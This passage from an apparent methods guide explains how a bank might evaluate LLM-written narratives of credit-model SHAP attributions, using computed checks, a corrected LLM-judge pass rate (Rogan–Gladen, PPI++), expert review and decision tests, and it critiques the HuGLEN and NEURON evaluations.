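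## Combining computed scores, model judges and human review

The bank can't determine from any single measure whether its narratives are ready for applicants, but it can come close by combining several. Computed checks cost almost nothing to run, so the bank can apply them to every text and reserve people's time for questions that only people can answer. Before running the evaluation on past applications, the bank writes down which results would stop the release, because it could otherwise be tempted to set limits that fit the results.

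| Step | Question | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | What do applicants and loan officers need from the text? | The narratives can't meet a legal requirement or an essential need |
| Computed checks on every text | Do the attributions fit the model, and does the text fit the attributions? | The attributions fail when the bank reruns the model, or errors are concentrated in one group of applicants |
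| LLM judge, tested on fresh human labels | Does the text make claims that the data don't support? | The bank can't be 95% sure that under 2% of passed texts are inaccurate |
| Expert review | What did the checks and the judge miss? | A serious kind of error that neither of them detects |
| Decision test | Do officers decide better with the narratives? | Officers accept more of the model's wrong recommendations |

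If a single text fails a check, the bank holds it back and sends a letter from a fixed template instead. The last column lists results that put the whole system in doubt.

### From a comment to a measure

Suppose several applicants ask in interviews whether 85% card utilisation is a lot. One of the nurses interviewed by Haas and colleagues wanted similar help, in the form of normal ranges for a patient's blood values. The bank can use the request in three places:

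| Use | Content |
|---|---|
| Input to the writer | Approved applicants typically use 10% to 40% of their limit |
| Computed check | The range in the text matches the input, and the text describes 85% as above it |
| Rubric item | A reader who knows nothing about credit scoring can tell whether the figure is high, typical or low |

Without the range in its input, the LLM would have to leave it out or make one up. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) gave their LLM statistics on the whole patient population, along with SHAP values, so it could explain a patient's risk of returning to the emergency department. The judge needs the range too, or it may reject correct comparisons, as Explingo's grader seems to have done.

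According to *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system for generating rubrics, a good item has a clear pass condition, tests one requirement, and makes sense without outside references or other items. "The letter gives typical ranges and is easy to follow" tests two requirements, so a fail would not show which one the letter missed. Rubricon also removes items that weak answers can satisfy. For example, a letter with no ranges would pass the item "Every typical range in the letter is correct".

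*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) automates turning comments into rubrics. Each rubric item contains a description of when it applies, the concern to raise, what separates it from similar items, and examples. The bank's item might exclude yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is a court judgment, because they have no typical range.

The researchers tested the rubrics by having Gemini 3.1 Pro use them to predict comments on new documents. In a separate call, the same model scored each prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it matched the actual comment. Over nine tasks, the average was 2.90 without a rubric and 4.93 with the final one. But the researchers had built the comments for seven of the tasks from existing rubrics. On the other two, which used real reviewers' comments, the score rose only from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays.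 The bank could use such a system to write a first draft of a rubric, but someone should decide which comments belong in it.

Some reviewers' comments should not become rubric items. If an officer writes that nine years in one job should count for more, a rubric item based on this comment would reward narratives that exaggerate the job's effect. The comment is about the credit model and should go to the people who maintain it.

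### Checks on every text

The bank tests the attributions first, because an error in them affects every narrative. It runs its SHAP software on small networks with known answers. It then reruns the credit model for a sample of applicants, changing features one at a time and in groups. These reruns could reveal that the software had swapped +12 and +7.

Next, an LLM extracts the claims from each narrative, and a program compares them with the SHAP table. Lukassen and colleagues justify using a program for the comparison by citing earlier work in which LLM judges reached the same conclusions as people about broad qualities but were weaker at checking numbers.

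The extraction needs precise instructions. The prompt in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* tells the LLM not to guess the predicted probability, to enter "NaN" (not a number) if the narrative doesn't state it, and not to confuse it with the decision threshold. If the bank refused applicants with a predicted risk above 25%, an extractor that confused the two could report that a correct letter gave the wrong risk.

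### Correcting the judge's pass rate

A program can't easily check a sentence such as "Paying off your card would bring you below our limit", so the bank has an LLM judge check whether the applicant's data, the SHAP table and the typical ranges support every statement. Suppose the judge passes 4,400 (88%) of 5,000 narratives that passed the computed checks.

The true share of accurate texts may differ, because the judge accepts some inaccurate texts and rejects some accurate ones. To measure these errors, loan officers label 200 other narratives, drawn at random from the same batch, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The bank has not used any of these narratives to write or adjust the judge's prompt. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a labelling form that displayed the verdict, and acknowledges that this pulls people's labels towards it.

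| Officers' label | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Inaccurate | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of accurate texts it accepts: 171 of 180, or 95%. Its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of inaccurate texts it rejects: 16 of 20, or 80%. It wrongly accepts the other 20%. With θ for the true share of accurate texts, the pass rate *p* is

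$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1} = \frac{0.88+0.80-1}{0.95+0.80-1} = \frac{0.68}{0.75} \approx 0.907$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). After the correction, an estimated 91% of the 5,000 narratives are accurate and about 467 are not. The judge accepts a fifth of those 467, or about 93, so about 2% of the 4,400 narratives it passes are inaccurate. It also rejects about 227 accurate narratives.

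The raw pass rate was lower than the true share of accurate texts here, but with this judge it is higher whenever that share is below 80%.

### What 200 labels can show

The judge's error rates are themselves uncertain. Sixteen out of 20 is compatible with a true specificity anywhere from 56% to 94%. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected share:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

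Here *n* is the number of texts the judge scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of inaccurate and accurate texts that people labelled. With *n* = 5,000, *m*₀ = 20 and *m*₁ = 180, and the researchers' adjustment for small samples, the 95% interval for the accurate share runs from 86% to 95%. Scoring more texts with the judge would barely narrow the interval, because over 90% of the variance comes from the human labels.

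To decide on the release, the bank needs the error rate among the narratives that the judge passed. The officers found 4 inaccurate narratives among 175 of these, which gives an interval of 0.6% to 5.7% for the error rate. About 30 to 250 of the 4,400 passed narratives would therefore be inaccurate, so the bank stops the release. If the officers had found no errors in 150 passed narratives, the bank could have been 95% sure that the rate was below 2%, because 0.98¹⁵⁰ is just under 0.05.

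The judge is more useful for screening individual texts than for estimating the overall share. The estimate from the officers' 200 labels alone is 90%, with an interval about 8 points wide, compared with 10 points for the corrected pass rate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than an estimate from human labels alone.

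A method called PPI++ combines the two sources. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for an unusually good or bad sample:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}}) = 0.90 + 0.62\,(0.880-0.875) \approx 0.903$$

*Ȳ* is the share that people labelled accurate, and the two *p*'s are the judge's pass rates on the 5,000 texts and on the 200 labelled ones. The weight λ is larger when the judge's verdicts predict the labels well. The interval is now only about 6 points wide. Fiedler found PPI++ the most reliable of the methods compared in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), provided that people label texts from each writing LLM separately.

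PPI++ requires the labelled texts to be a random sample of the texts being evaluated. If the bank instead wants to label extra faulty texts to measure the judge's specificity more precisely, it could use the Rogan–Gladen correction. This method allows the share of accurate texts to differ between the labelled set and the set being evaluated, but the judge must make errors at the same rates in both.

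### When the correction goes wrong

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured judges' error rates on a full test set and applied them to easier subsets. Thirty of the 35 corrected accuracies came out above 100%. Too few labels can also produce impossible rates. In the study of recommendation systems, one estimate of specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates that used it fell below zero. Readers can tell that these results are wrong because they are impossible, but a wrong result of 91% would look plausible.

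Fiedler describes a more dangerous case, in which Mistral Large judged two LLMs' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but in the judge's raw verdicts it was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both LLMs' results with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that clearly excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so one set of error rates could not fit both LLMs. If the bank switches to a new writing LLM, it needs new labels even if it keeps the same judge.

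Comparing two prompts also takes more labels than evaluating one. With 48 labelled cases per version, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) could not rule out a corrected difference of zero between the versions.

A judge that rejects almost nothing may be missing the errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge for AI agents that handle transactions detected about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. A near-zero rejection rate from such a judge gives almost no information about how common errors are.

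### Expert review and the decision test

After fixing the faults it found, the bank generates new narratives and repeats the checks. Officers, complaints staff and a lawyer then review all the flagged texts and a random sample of those that passed. The random sample can reveal errors nobody thought to look for, such as a letter that seems to promise approval next year. The flagged texts contain more errors, so reviewing them is a quick way to learn what goes wrong.

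The two sets of results must stay separate. If the officers had labelled all 600 texts the judge rejected and added them to the 200 random ones, the judge would have seemed to catch 99% of inaccurate texts instead of 80%. It would also have seemed to accept only 42% of accurate ones, instead of 95%.

In the decision test, officers decide on past applications with and without the narratives. These include some where the model was wrong and some with corrupted inputs. The bank reports the officers' accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. The bank knows whether an applicant repaid only if it granted the loan, so for past refusals it would need another standard, such as the judgment of a panel of senior officers who haven't seen the model's score.

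### When the measures disagree

Suppose a narrative names card utilisation as the main reason for the applicant's 35% risk. It matches the SHAP table, and the judge gives it full marks, but an experienced officer objects that missed payments usually matter more. The judge's score is not evidence against the objection, because the judge was given only the same table. Rerunning the credit model with each factor removed in turn can settle the question. If removing the missed payments lowers the predicted risk more, the officer is right and the table is wrong.

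Experts can also be wrong about the model. An officer might reject a narrative because it says that having no checking account lowered the risk, as it does in the German credit data. If rerunning the model confirms the effect, the narrative is faithful. The officer may still have found a flaw in the model, but rewriting the narrative to sound more sensible would hide that flaw.

Other objections rely on information the judge was never given. For example, a lawyer might point out that a letter mentions a debt the bank is not allowed to consider. Fixing this requires adding a rubric item, listing the forbidden factors in the judge's prompt, and then collecting a new round of labels.

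If experts praise a text that fails a computed check, the bank should compare the text with the table by hand. The extractor may have misread the text, or the experts may have liked the style and overlooked a reversed sign. If every rating is high but officers make worse decisions, the narratives may be too persuasive. Averaging the scores would hide these problems.

### HuGLEN

In *Human-Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation*, Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) present HuGLEN, a procedure for choosing which LLM should write explanations. They tested it on a model that predicts the error rate of a planned connection in a fibre-optic network, using LLMs to turn the model's SHAP values into text for network engineers.

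| Result | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|
| Ratings of 40 explanations | Four human experts |
| Choice among eight candidate judges | Comparison with the experts' ratings |
| Ratings of 100 explanations from each of seven LLMs | Prometheus-7B, the judge that agreed best |
| Final ranking of the seven LLMs | A formula that combines quality and size |

The ratings were yes or no for correctness and for scope (whether the text stressed the most important points), and 0 to 5 for usefulness. Gemma 3 12B came first in the final ranking.

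Choosing a judge by its agreement with experts is better than picking one untested. But the researchers compared eight judges on the same 40 texts, so the winner's lead may be partly due to chance, and they did not collect new labels to check. All 40 texts also came from one LLM, DeepSeek-R1 32B, while the judge went on to rate texts from six others. The experts never rated any texts by Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler's biology example shows how serious this problem can be.

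For correctness and scope, agreement was the percentage of ratings on which the judge and the experts matched. If the experts had called 38 of the 40 texts correct, a judge that always answered "correct" would have reached 95%. Prometheus later gave most of the LLMs nearly perfect scores on both criteria. Either the texts were very good or the judge was lenient, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity would have helped to tell which.

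HuGLEN's quality index is the average of the three ratings, with usefulness divided by five. Here is an invented comparison of two LLMs:

| | Correct | Good scope | Usefulness | Quality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM A | 90% | 95% | 4.5 | 0.917 |
| LLM B | 100% | 95% | 3.9 | 0.910 |

LLM A ranks first even though one in ten of its explanations is wrong. Explingo's weighted total has the same weakness. Users of HuGLEN can change the weights, but setting a minimum for correctness would be safer.

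The final formula rescales the index so that the worst LLM gets 0 and the best gets 1, however close their original values are. Quality counts for up to 70 points and small size for up to 30. Rezaei and colleagues report about 78 points for Gemma 3 12B. But with the seven LLMs they list, which range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the formula gives it at most 72.5, so they may have calculated the score differently.

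### NEURON

*NEURON* explains predictions of whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. An LLM, Qwen 2.5 14B, writes the narratives using SHAP values, clinical notes, medical knowledge and thresholds for abnormal values. The abstract reports that the narratives scored 0.807 on "human-aligned metrics", compared with 0.558 for SHAP values written out as text. Both scores came from an LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b. No clinicians rated the explanations, although the researchers plan to survey some.

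| | SHAP as text | Narrative | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution covered | | 0.942 | Formula |
| Features with correct name, value and direction | | 0.718 | Formula |
| Fit with clinical rules | | 0.683 | Formula |
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 | LLM judge |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 | LLM judge |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 | LLM judge |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 | LLM judge |

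The human-aligned score is the average of the last four rows. Almost all of the narratives' advantage comes from plausibility, usefulness and sensemaking, while faithfulness is nearly the same for both. A reader who sees only the scores of 0.807 and 0.558 could easily conclude that the narratives describe the model better.

The coverage of 94% also counts features whose direction the text gets wrong. Under the stricter measure in the same table, 72% of the required features had the correct name, value and direction. Neither measure penalises additions, and the researchers report that the LLM still included information that was not in its input. Part of the coverage is due to ordinary software, which wrote the passages on the main drivers and passed them to the LLM.

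The researchers generated the explanations 30 times from the same patient's data. Their confidence intervals therefore measure variation between runs, not between patients.

Neither HuGLEN nor NEURON tests a narrative's claims by rerunning the predictive model, and neither measures anyone's decisions. Wrong predictions would be the most important cases in a test of decisions. NEURON's best-performing model identified only 18% of the patients who died, and neither design would show whether a fluent explanation of low risk led a doctor to overlook the danger to the rest.
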